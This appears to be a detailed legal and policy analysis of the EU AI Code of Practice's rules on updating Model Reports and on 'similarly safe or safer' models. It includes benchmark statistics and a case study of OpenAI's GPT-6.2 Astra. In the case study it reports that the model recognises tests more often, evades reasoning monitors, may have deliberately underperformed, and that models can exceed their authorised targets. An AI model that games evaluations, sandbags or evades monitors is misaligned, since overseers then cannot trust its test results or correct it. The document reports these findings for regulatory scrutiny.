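A Signatory has five business days after confirming an updated Model Report to send it to the AI Office. Unlike a first report, an updated one can therefore arrive after the changed model is released, even if the Signatory does not use the permitted delay.

The wait is longer if the company also uses the delay of up to 15 business days. For example, if it confirms an update on the morning of Monday 1 February 2027 and releases the changed version later that day, the full update could be due on any of three dates, ignoring public holidays.

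| How the company applies the rules | The full update is due by |
|---|---|
| It does not use the delay | Monday 8 February |
| It counts the 15 days from confirmation | Monday 22 February |
| It adds the 15 days to the original five | Monday 1 March |

The date of 1 March depends on how Measure 7.7 is read. The measure allows a Signatory to delay providing an update "by up to 15 business days", which most naturally means 15 business days from when the update would otherwise have been due. A cautious company would count from confirmation instead and send the update by 22 February. The text expressly extends the delay to updates, so it is hard to argue that the company cannot use the delay at all. That argument rests on the delay's stated purpose, which is to help a company place a model on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a new version of a model already on sale is still the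 same model and is not placed on the market again.

Because the company must send an interim version of the report first, officials should know well before 1 March why it is going ahead. They may have to wait until then for the test results and a description of the changed model.

The chapter also uses two words for the end of an update. A company must have "completed" the update before releasing the change, but the five business days start only when the update is "confirmed". A company could try to delay the deadline by finishing the text before the release and leaving it unsigned for a month. The better reading is that an update is complete only when the people who must approve it have done so.

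### The six-month update

If a model is among the most capable that a Signatory has on the market, the Signatory must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has undermined the justification. For example, if the AI Office received the last report on 1 March 2027, the next is due by 1 September. An update after an incident in June would presumably restart the six months, because the AI Office would then have a new full assessment.

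The chapter does not specify how many of a company's models count as its "most capable", but the plural suggests that more than one can. For example, a company may sell a general model with the best overall scores and a smaller one that is better at finding software flaws. Given the chapter's purpose, the company should treat both as among its most capable, since the smaller one may pose the greater cyber risk. A model that has clearly fallen behind the company's newer ones needs an update only when something undermines its justification.

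A Signatory can skip the six-month update in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the AI Office last received the report or an update.
- The Signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every systemic risk the Signatory has identified.

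None of these exceptions affects the duty to update after new evidence. Suppose a company has left its model unchanged for a year, but criminals have learned to use it for large-scale fraud. The company can skip the six-month update, but it probably still needs to update the report because the model's use has changed.

A fixed interval is useful mainly because it does not depend on the company noticing a problem or admitting to one. But it is not based on risk, so a company may have to write a new report about a model that poses no new danger. The exception for unchanged models addresses much of this problem.

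The exception for a coming successor is harder to apply. It applies if the company "will place" the new model on the market in less than a month. Suppose an update is due on 1 September, and the company skips it because it plans to launch a more capable model on 20 September. In mid-September its testers find a problem, and the launch moves to November. If only the outcome counts, the company never qualified and its update has been late since 1 September. If an honest expectation on the due date is enough, the company was exempt until the launch slipped, but the chapter gives no new deadline for the update after that.

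The company might then set a new date in early October and claim the exception again, and it could repeat this for as long as its plans kept slipping. But the exception probably exists to spare companies from writing two long reports within a few weeks, and that reason no longer applies once the successor is months away. The sensible course is for the company to start the update as soon as it knows of the delay, and to tell the AI Office. Much of the work will be useful anyway, because the company will want recent results for the old model when it assesses the new one.

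The successor must also be placed on the EU market, so a launch only in the United States does not count. It is less clear whether a new version of the same model counts as "a more capable model". The Commission's guidelines suggest it does not, because they treat an upgrade as part of the same model, but the Code's glossary suggests it does, because it treats each version as a separate model in some comparisons. A company that plans to release only an upgrade should not rely on this exception. A material upgrade will need an updated report before release in any case.

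### Changes the company considers immaterial

The largest gap in these rules is that the company itself decides whether a deliberate change triggers an update, and the deadline applies only to changes that do. If the company concludes that its justification still holds, it can release the new version without a full assessment or an updated report. It doesn't have to tell the AI Office about this decision at the time.

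The company also does not need to claim that the new version is similarly safe to an earlier model. That claim must meet conditions set out in the chapter, including benchmark scores no higher than the earlier model's apart from minor increases, and the company must justify it in the Model Report. Deciding that a change is immaterial involves no such test, so it is the easier route for a point release (a new version of an existing model).

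Companies have a strong incentive to treat a change as immaterial. A material change may require weeks of testing before release, whereas an immaterial one can be released once the engineers have finished and the company has run any checks its Framework requires, which may only be lighter-touch evaluations.

There are good reasons to allow some changes without an update. Developers correct small faults all the time, and a full assessment for each one would take staff away from more serious risks. The chapter also requires the safety margin in a justification to allow for uncertainty about risk, including improvements in capability after the assessment. If the margin already covers some growth in capability, a version that stays within it does not necessarily undermine the justification.

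Small changes can add up to a required update. The test in Measure 7.6 is whether the justification in the report still holds, so the company has to compare each version with the report, not with the previous release. For example, the model that completed 20% of the hacking tasks when the company wrote its report had a limit of 35%. Version 5.1 completes 26%, version 5.2 31% and version 5.3 37%. The company could call every step minor, because each score is only five or six points above the one before. But version 5.3 clearly needs an update before release, because it exceeds the limit. Version 5.2 arguably does too, since it has used up 11 of the 15 points of margin.

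A Signatory can reduce such arguments by defining a material change in its Framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, has a section on updates to Model Reports. A company could use such a section to set a numerical threshold, for instance by requiring an update after any rise of five points since the last report. The Code does not require that much precision.

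For a company's most capable models, the six-month update also limits the gap. A change triggers an immediate update only if it is material, but the six-month update's exception for unchanged models does not include the word "material". Read literally, that exception no longer applies after even a modest improvement. The company would then have to report on versions 5.1 and 5.2 within six months of its last report, even if it considered the changes unimportant, unless another exception applied. For example, it could still skip the update if it launched a successor soon enough.

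The changelog records changes to the report, not every change to the model, and a Signatory writes one only when it updates the report. The updated report must describe the versions on the market or in use and those about to be released, so a version that the Signatory released and withdrew between two reports might not appear in either.

### Checks on the company's judgement

The conditions that a company names in its first report are the most direct check. Once the AI Office has them in writing, the company will find it hard to explain why an event it had predicted no longer matters. Their value depends on their wording. "The model scores above 35% on our hacking tests" is easy to apply, while "the model's cyber capabilities increase significantly" is as open to dispute as Measure 7.6 itself. Officials have good reason to ask for more precise conditions when they read the first report,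 before any dispute arises.

Measure 3.5 requires Signatories to gather information about a model's capabilities, behaviour and effects after release, partly to decide whether its report needs updating. The time allowed for an evidence-based update starts only when the company becomes aware of the grounds for it, so without this duty a company could gain time by remaining ignorant.

Signatories must take into account the chapter's examples of monitoring methods, which include user feedback, rewards for people who find faults, and searches of public forums and known malware. Companies that offer their own products based on the model must also monitor the model in those products. At the July 2026 Taskforce meeting, the AI Office explained how analysing the way people use a model can form part of this monitoring. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright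 obligations* also reports that such analysis can contribute to systemic risk assessments. For example, a company would have grounds to update its report if it found many users relying on a supposedly minor new feature for hacking.

Unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question, the Signatory must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning if it is available. Because the duty covers the most capable version on the market, it should extend to a new version that the Signatory released without updating its report. The evaluators may publish their findings, and the Signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The evaluators could therefore show that a change the Signatory called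 immaterial was material, but only after people had started using the new version.

A company's employees or customers may notice a skipped update before an outside evaluator does. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. An engineer who disagreed with a decision to skip an update could report it through the whistleblower tool.

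The AI Office can also ask to see how the company reached its decision. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies do not have to disclose their choices about what "safe" means or when to stop testing as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This slightly overstates the problem for Signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. These arguably include a decision that a new version needs no report update. But nothing requires the company to announce that decision, so the AI Office has to know enough to ask for it.

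Several critics see this reliance on companies' own accounts as a wider problem. GovAI finds limited visibility of how developers monitor, escalate and respond to new biological risk findings, both before and after release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which points out that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' self-declarations. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including their evaluation results. Officials could then run the tests on version 5.2 themselves and would not have to accept the company's view that it was a minor change.

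Uuk also reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An updated Model Report would cover much of this. The requests do not prove that either company failed to send one, because the updates are confidential and the Commission may have wanted more detail. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

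## How a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer"

A Signatory can do less work on a new model if it shows that the model is about as safe as one whose risks it already knows. For example, it no longer has to find outside evaluators for the new model. Appendix 2 of the safety chapter sets separate conditions for the two models. The known model must qualify as a "safe reference model", and the new one must compare well enough with it to count as "similarly safe or safer".

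### Where the idea came from

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, instead used the term "safely derived models", which suggests a model made from another one, for example by fine-tuning or distillation. The final text requires no such link, so a model trained from scratch can qualify if it compares well with the reference model. Fine-tuning the reference model doesn't guarantee that the result will qualify. METR (2025) updated its template for company Frameworks to follow the change. The new template replaces a version based on the third draft and has a section on "similarly safe or safer models".

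The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no performance indicators and relied on more precise reporting commitments instead. That probably made it more important to decide which models would require less paperwork.

None of the chapter's recitals is about this concept, and the recital on proportionality is the closest to a stated reason for it. If a company has shown that its most capable model is safe enough, it will probably learn little about systemic risk from a month of testing one of its weaker models. Qualified evaluators are also hard to find, and Samwald and colleagues have a separate rule for Signatories that search for them and fail.

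Siméon Campos, the founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, says the "similarly safe or safer" clause is one of those that keep the Code focused on the most advanced models. In a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice*, he gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at once and releases all three. The clause is meant for a developer that can demonstrate the safety of Opus, the largest of the three, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

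### Choosing the reference model

A model can serve as the reference model if it was on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. A later model qualifies only if it has been through a full assessment, the Signatory has found its systemic risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.

These dates leave a small gap. A model launched on 25 July 2025 is too new to qualify by age, but old enough that its first report is not due until August 2027. It cannot serve as a reference model until its developer completes the assessment and sends that report.

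The need for a report also causes a problem when a company releases several models together, as in Campos's example. Suppose a company launches a large and a small model on 1 February 2027 and uses the full delay for the large one, so its report arrives on 22 February. On a strict reading, the large model is not a safe reference model until then, so the small one has gone on sale without qualifying as similarly safe or safer. The company can avoid this by sending the large model's full report by launch day.

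The Signatory must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations. The chapter assumes that a Signatory has this visibility into its own models, and into another developer's model if it has all the information it would need to carry out a full assessment itself, including the model's weights.

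A competitor's model that the Signatory can reach only through an API will therefore almost never be suitable. Downloadable weights help a great deal, because the Signatory can run any tests it likes and remove the safeguards to see what the model can do. But a full assessment also draws on other information, such as how the developer trained the model and how people use it, and the developer may have published little of this. The Signatory could still argue that it knows enough, because the chapter allows for sufficient visibility outside the cases where it is assumed, but it would then have to leave a wider safety margin for what it does not know.

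The same history requirement applies to another developer's model. The model meets it if it was on the EU market before 10 July 2025, or if its developer has assessed it and sent the AI Office a Model Report. Developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have not committed to sending these reports, so their newer models will usually be unsuitable, even if anyone can download the weights. Signatories' reports are confidential, so a rival would have to ask whether one exists. In practice, the most likely outside reference model is an open model from before July 2025 that a Signatory has modified and wants to compare with its own version.

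A model with a suitable history and full documentation still cannot serve as the standard for comparison if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are not acceptable. This condition matters most for older models that qualify by age alone. If researchers have shown that anyone can remove a 2024 model's safeguards in minutes and then get useful help with a biological weapon, a company cannot use that model as its standard for biological risk. It may not be able to use the model as its standard for manipulation risk either, because the wording covers "the systemic risks stemming from the model", not only the risk the company wants to compare.

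### Comparing the new model

The Signatory then carries out the first step of a full assessment on the new model, which is to identify the systemic risks and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm. The new model qualifies only if the Signatory does not reasonably foresee a "materially different" scenario for it. For example, the reference model might only answer questions, while the new one can also operate a computer for days without supervision. A criminal could ask the reference model for advice on attacking a hospital's network, but could leave the new one to carry out the attack. The new model would fail for cyber offence, even if both models score the same on every test of hacking knowledge.

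There must also be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk. This includes differences in safeguards and tendencies as well as abilities. A new model that has no more knowledge of pathogens than the reference model, but refuses fewer dangerous requests, does not qualify for biological risk. The chapter also rules out a model if there are "other reasonable grounds" to believe that the risk has materially increased. Those grounds can exist whether or not the company has noticed them, so a company can't ensure that its model qualifies by not looking for differences.

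The remaining condition is that the new model must score no higher than the reference model on all the relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The margin allows for rises that may be due to chance. The Signatory may also disregard real but minor increases in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.

The tests must be "light-weight benchmarks" that are at least state of the art. The chapter does not define "light-weight", but it presumably means quick to run, such as a set of questions with fixed answers rather than a study in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model's help. Light-weight benchmarks are different from lighter-touch evaluations, the quick checks between full assessments, which do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. The benchmarks do, because the Signatory must run them under Measure 3.2, which applies those standards.

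A company therefore cannot use scores from its routine automated checks as the comparison. Under Appendix 3, a qualified team has to draw out the model's full abilities, with at least as much skill as likely misusers would have, and guard against the model hiding what it can do. If the team tested the reference model with its best prompts and tools, it cannot test the new one with default settings. The results must also be reproducible and as accurate as scientifically possible, which the team can show through large enough samples and measures of statistical power, among other ways.

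Finally, the Signatory has to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty about the benchmark scores, the comparison of the models' characteristics and its own visibility into the reference model.

### One risk and one version at a time

A model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" separately for each systemic risk. If it qualifies for biological risk but not for cyber offence, the Signatory is spared work only on biological risk. The wording also seems to allow a different reference model for each risk. A model qualifies fully only if it passes for all four compulsory risks and any others the Signatory has identified.

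Each comparison is also between single versions, although the chapter usually uses "model" more broadly. Suppose a company sells a general version of its model and a less restricted one for vetted security firms. Even if the company shows that the general version is similarly safe to last year's general version, the less restricted one still needs its own comparison.

A fair comparison also tests both models under the same conditions. The company should test them with their safeguards off to see whether the new model is more capable, since refusals can hide ability, and with their safeguards on to see whether the new model's safeguards are as good. The chapter does not spell this out, but comparing a new model with safeguards to an old one without them would measure safeguards and abilities together, and a company could easily mistake one for the other.

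### What a benchmark can show

Benchmark scores are estimates. A model that can answer 60% of all questions of a certain kind might answer 56% or 64% of the 200 that happen to be on a test. When a company compares two models, chance affects both scores. If each model answers 200 questions and scores near 60%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.096

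or about 9.6 percentage points. The new model could score 67% against the reference model's 60%, and the gap might still be due to chance.

Precision improves slowly as tests get larger. The table gives the margin for different numbers of questions, and the chance that a real improvement of two points, from 60% to 62%, would show up as statistically significant.

| Questions per model | 95% margin on the difference | Chance of detecting a 2-point rise |
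|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 points | 6% |
| 500 | 6.1 points | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 15% |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 25% |
| 9,400 | 1.4 points | 80% |

The last row comes from the usual formula for sample size, (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.02², where 0.84 is the value for an 80% chance of detection. Few benchmarks for dangerous abilities have nearly that many questions, because experts have to write and check them.

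A company needs far fewer questions if it gives both models the same ones and compares the answers question by question. Most questions are either easy for both models or too hard for both, so only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between them. If 10% of the questions are like this, about 1,950 questions are enough to detect the two-point rise. Running the same 200 questions ten times also has a limited benefit, because it averages out the randomness in each model's answers but doesn't make the 200 questions more representative.

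If *all* the scores must be no higher, almost no equally safe model would qualify without some allowance for error. When two models are equally capable, the new one has about an even chance of scoring no higher on any one benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks, its chance of doing so on all of them is about one in a thousand.

A company might therefore let the new model exceed each of the reference model's scores by the full 9.6 points. If the two models were equally capable, the new one would then pass all ten comparisons 78% of the time. But a model that was really five points better would pass any single comparison 83% of the time, so a company that ran only one benchmark would usually miss the improvement. The chapter does not specify the number of benchmarks.

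An allowance of 9.6 points is hard to reconcile with the text. It is not "negligible", and the duty to add a safety margin means that measurement error should make it harder for a model to qualify. Finding no statistically significant difference is therefore not enough, since a small test will produce that result for almost any pair of similar models.

A better method is to decide in advance the largest rise in score that would leave the risk materially unchanged, then show that the true rise is very probably smaller. Suppose a company sets that limit at three points and wants 95% confidence. With 200 separate questions for each model, it would fail even if the two scores were identical, because the new model could still be up to eight points better. It would need about 1,450 questions per model, or about 300 if both models answered the same questions and differed on 10% of them. A 300-question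 test is still light-weight, so a company can meet the condition with a well-designed comparison.

The condition is much easier to meet when the new model is plainly weaker. If the new model scores 45% on 200 questions and the reference model scores 60%, the gap is well outside the margin of error, so the company doesn't need elaborate statistics.

### A small model distilled from a larger one

A small model that a company has trained to imitate one of its larger models is the most natural candidate for "similarly safe or safer" status, provided the small model still counts as a model with systemic risk. The company knows both models well, the larger one has had a full assessment, and the smaller one usually scores lower.

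However, the small model may not score lower on every test. If a company trained it mainly to write code, it could match or beat the larger model on a hacking benchmark while scoring far lower in biology. It would then qualify as similarly safe or safer for biological risk, but might not for cyber offence.

Low cost can also create a new scenario. A political campaign that found the large model too expensive might use the small one to hold millions of personal conversations with voters. The small model would be slightly less persuasive in each conversation, but the campaign could reach many more people. The chapter lists scalability as a possible source of systemic risk, so the company has to consider this scenario even if the small model scores lower on every persuasion test.

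Safeguards may be the hardest part. A small model trained on a larger one's answers may not learn to refuse the same requests, and it may not have the same filters. Suppose the large model answers 60% of a set of dangerous questions correctly in tests, but a filter blocks nearly all such requests from the public. The small model answers 45% correctly and has no filter. It is less capable, but the public can get more dangerous help from it. Unless the company adds a comparable filter, the small model does not qualify.

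OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, included a flagship called Sol, a cheaper model called Terra and the cheapest, Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three as "High" for both cyber and biological risk, and describes safeguards adapted to what each model can do. If OpenAI wanted to treat Luna as similarly safe to Sol, whether or not it had made Luna by distillation, it would have to explain any safeguard that Sol had and Luna lacked. The shared rating would not be enough, because two models rated High can still differ materially.

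OpenAI already documents some models by reference to others. In October 2026, it published its safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum has no standing under the Code, but a Model Report for a similarly safe model could take a comparable form if it also justified why the model meets each condition.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra

A point release that improves on a company's best model is harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. It scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The exam does not directly measure a systemic risk, but the higher score and lower cost are reasons to look closely for an increase in risk.

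GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's own model, so OpenAI has enough visibility into it. The model meets the history requirement only if OpenAI had fully assessed it and the AI Office had received its Model Report. The public record does not show that both happened. If they did, the outcome depends on the risk.

For loss of control, GPT-6.2 Astra almost certainly fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, so the earlier GPT-6 Astra had not met it. The chapter lists self-improvement and the autonomous improvement of other AI systems as ways people could lose control. The card also reports that the new model shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, and that in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These are known differences that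 could materially increase the risk.

OpenAI could reply that the two models performed similarly on most of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. This objection is strong here because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

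The case for similar safety also seems to fail on cyber offence, although the test results are less informative. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as the most capable models it has released for cybersecurity, and rates both as "Critical", the level above High. The improvement could still be small, and the chapter allows for minor increases, but the more dangerous a model already is, the harder it is to argue that a further increase makes no material difference.

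The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models had to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth.

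These results are only weak evidence that the models are equally capable. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, a model's true success rate could be as low as 78%, and with 11 in 11, it could be as low as 76%. More importantly, both models reached the top of the scale, so the test could not have shown that one was better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for that model on ExploitBench, another cyber benchmark. No later model can exceed that score, so any successor would pass a comparison on ExploitBench, however dangerous it was. A benchmark on which the reference model has a perfect score should not count as a relevant state-of-the-art test for this purpose.

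Tests of bad behaviour do not have this weakness when the reference model does well. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built one to measure how often a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. If a successor did it even occasionally, the test could show the increase.

Biological risk is the closest case. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the independent evaluator SecureBio reported "mixed changes" compared with earlier models and no clear jump in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It did modestly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge.

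Taken literally, the requirement that no score be higher is failed if two are. OpenAI would have to show that the rises were within a negligible margin of error or made no material difference to the risk. A three-point rise would be well within the 9.6-point margin of a 200-question test, but a test that imprecise could not establish whether the rise was negligible. SecureBio also left out the questions that a model refused to answer. If the two models refused different questions, they were scored on slightly different tests, and a company would need to correct for that before comparing the scores.

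OpenAI could still make a reasonable case on ability alone. The system card's biology results also support that case. Mowshowitz summarises them as slightly lower scores on the tests for the High level and a small net gain on those for the Critical level. He worries that the model may have recognised these tests and deliberately underperformed, though more because such behaviour worries him in general than because of the scores.

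The safeguards were a bigger obstacle. SecureBio tested an early variant with its outer filters switched off and found that it rarely refused one class of dangerous request that earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all in the test. Variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout. The early variant would have failed the comparison because of a known weakness in one layer of its protection, while the updated one might have passed. A company that had already claimed the status for biological risk would not have needed an outside evaluator and might not have found the problem before release.

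No public source shows OpenAI claiming that GPT-6.2 Astra is similarly safe or safer for any risk. SecureBio had access to the model before release, which is consistent with OpenAI not having claimed the status for biology. This isn't proof, because a company may invite outside evaluators even when the Code does not require them.

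## What the status removes, what it leaves, and how it is lost

A similarly safe or safer model still needs a Model Report, on the same deadline as any other model. The status lifts only a few duties, mostly to do with outside testing and publication. It also adds to the report, because Measure 7.3 requires the Signatory to explain how the older model meets the three conditions for a safe reference model and how the new one meets the three conditions for a similarly safe or safer model. A Signatory that claims the status for all four compulsory risks must cover these six conditions for each risk, or 24 points in all, though many will overlap if it uses one reference model throughout.

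In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos calls the clause "pretty broad ranging", and it is broad in the number of models it could cover. The experts who led the drafting wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Many of these will be weaker than the best models and could qualify. Each will still need a report, so the status will not reduce the number of reports the AI Office receives.

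### The duties that fall away

| Duty that falls away | The model must qualify for | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent external evaluators in a full assessment (Appendix 3.5) | The risk in question | Little |
| Free access for such evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | The risk in question | Whether the version with the fewest safeguards must qualify separately |
| An updated report every six months (Measure 7.6) | Every systemic risk the Signatory has identified | Whether every version must qualify |
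| A published summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Probably every identified risk | Whether one risk is enough |
| A published summary of the Framework (Measure 10.2) | Probably every identified risk, and all the Signatory's models must qualify | Whether "all" includes models the company has withdrawn |

Outside testing is the most important of these. Without the status, a Signatory must bring in qualified evaluators for each systemic risk and give them enough access, information, time and computing power. It may not store or analyse their test inputs or the model's answers without their permission. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which reports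 on the workshop, calls the involvement of external evaluators "a key element" in dealing with systemic risks. If the final system is strict, suitable evaluators will be harder to find and companies will have more reason to claim the status.

A Signatory can also go without outside evaluators if it looks for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A company that relies on the status has no separate duty to do this, because the comparison should already include a safety margin.

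The exemption from giving evaluators access after release may also leave some researchers without protection from retaliation. Under Measure 3.5, Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. If a company does not have to admit any evaluators for biological risk, the promise may protect nobody who studies that risk, and a researcher who tests the model through an ordinary account would have to rely on the company's goodwill.

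The exemption from six-month updates spares a company a full assessment as well as a report. METR's template for company Frameworks applies the exemption directly to the assessment. In practice, the exemption will help few models, because the six-month rule covers only a company's most capable models, and a small model that is much weaker than its reference model is usually outside the rule. Since an updated report covers all the versions that create a risk, the safer reading is that the exemption requires all of them to qualify.

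### Who can skip the published summaries

The summary of a Model Report outlines the assessment results and the safeguards. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that these summaries enable public scrutiny and peer review.

Measure 10.2 requires no summary if the model "is a similarly safe or safer model". It does not specify for which risks, even though a model gains that status one risk at a time. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which studies another commitment, uses the common methods for interpreting unclear passages, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words and then considering the surrounding text, related law and the purpose of the rule.

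A company could argue from the wording of Measure 10.2 alone that a model needs to be similarly safe for only one systemic risk to be exempt from publishing a summary. The exemption from six-month updates expressly requires the status "for each identified systemic risk", and Measure 10.2 may omit those words deliberately. But Signatories must publish "insofar as necessary", which suggests that they could leave out the part on a qualifying risk and publish the rest. The purpose of the rule also counts strongly against the company. If its new model is similarly safe for biological risk but much better at hacking, the comparison on biology is no reason to withhold a summary of the hacking risk. A cautious company would therefore publish a summary for every risk that does not qualify. The AI Office could settle the question without amending the Code, since the European Commission says it may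 issue guidance on the Code's concepts.

A Signatory is excused from the Framework summary only if *all* its models are similarly safe or safer. A company that uses its own flagship as the reference model would have to show that the flagship is itself similarly safe to something else. Two equally capable models could in theory each serve as the other's reference, but that would make the test meaningless. The exemption makes more sense for a company whose models are all no more capable than an open model from before July 2025, or than an older model of its own that it has withdrawn. A company that keeps improving its best model is unlikely ever to qualify. The AI Office receives the full Framework whether or not the exemption applies.

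### The duties that remain

For a similarly safe or safer model, Samwald and colleagues leave these duties in place:

- **Risk identification.** The Signatory must identify the model's systemic risks and write scenarios for them. It cannot make the comparison without this step.
- **The acceptance decision.** It must decide whether the new model's own risks are acceptable under its Framework, with a safety margin.
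- **Mitigations.** It must keep appropriate safeguards on the model and, unless a separate exemption applies, protect the model against theft.
- **Monitoring.** It must run lighter-touch evaluations and follow how the model behaves after release, by means other than free access for outside evaluators.
- **Event-triggered updates.** It must update the report when something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks.
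- **Incident reporting.** It must report serious incidents to the AI Office on the usual deadlines.
- **Organisation and records.** It must assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company, and keep technical documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market.

It is less clear how much of its own testing a company must do. No provision exempts a similarly safe model from internal evaluations, which include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, or expressly reduces them. But the comparison requires only light-weight benchmarks, and the rule on lost status mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. A company could therefore argue that the benchmarks are enough for a qualifying risk.

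That probably goes too far, because benchmarks with fixed questions rarely reveal behaviour that nobody expected. The recital on proportionality supports a middle course, in which the company still does open-ended testing but adjusts its depth to the risk. That might mean a few days of work for a small model that scores far below its reference.

The status does not bind the Commission either. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can test models even before release, so it could check a doubtful comparison itself. Companies also have less room for error than they did at first. According to the European Commission, until August 2026 the AI Office treated Signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. A company that now skips outside testing because of a weak comparison risks a fine if doing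 so breaches the Act.

### Other ways to shorten a report

A Signatory can save work on a Model Report without claiming that the model is similarly safe. When it repeats a full assessment, it need not redo the parts of the model's earlier assessments that still hold. For example, if a company gives its model a web browser, it may have to repeat the hacking tests but could keep most of its assessment of radiological weapons risk.

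This rule covers earlier assessments of the same model. For a new model, the company can reuse what the chapter calls "model-independent information", such as a literature review on how terrorists have tried to obtain pathogens. It cannot simply copy test results from an earlier model.

A company can cite an earlier report or notification to the AI Office instead of repeating its contents, but it must still do the same testing. If two models have the same protection against theft, the second report can refer to the description in the first. The company must still check that the description is accurate for both models.

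Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs) may give less detail, to the extent that their size and capacity require it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added definitions of both to the AI Act, and the Code uses them. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and an SMC fewer than 750, and both must also stay under financial limits. Few companies of that size can afford to train a model with systemic risk, but one could become the provider of such a model by heavily modifying someone else's. That company would still need outside evaluators, though it could ask the AI Office for help.

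### The separate exemption from security measures

Commitment 6 requires Signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. They must plan for attackers including a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

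Unlike similarly safe status, this exemption depends only on capabilities, so the company does not compare safeguards or risk scenarios. The downloadable model does not have to be safe, and nobody needs to have assessed it.

A model can therefore have one exemption without the other. Suppose a company's new model is similarly safe to its last flagship, and both are more capable than any downloadable model. The company can skip outside testing but must still protect the new model in full under Commitment 6. Another company's model might be weaker than a downloadable rival but have no suitable reference model. That company is exempt from Commitment 6 but still needs outside evaluators.

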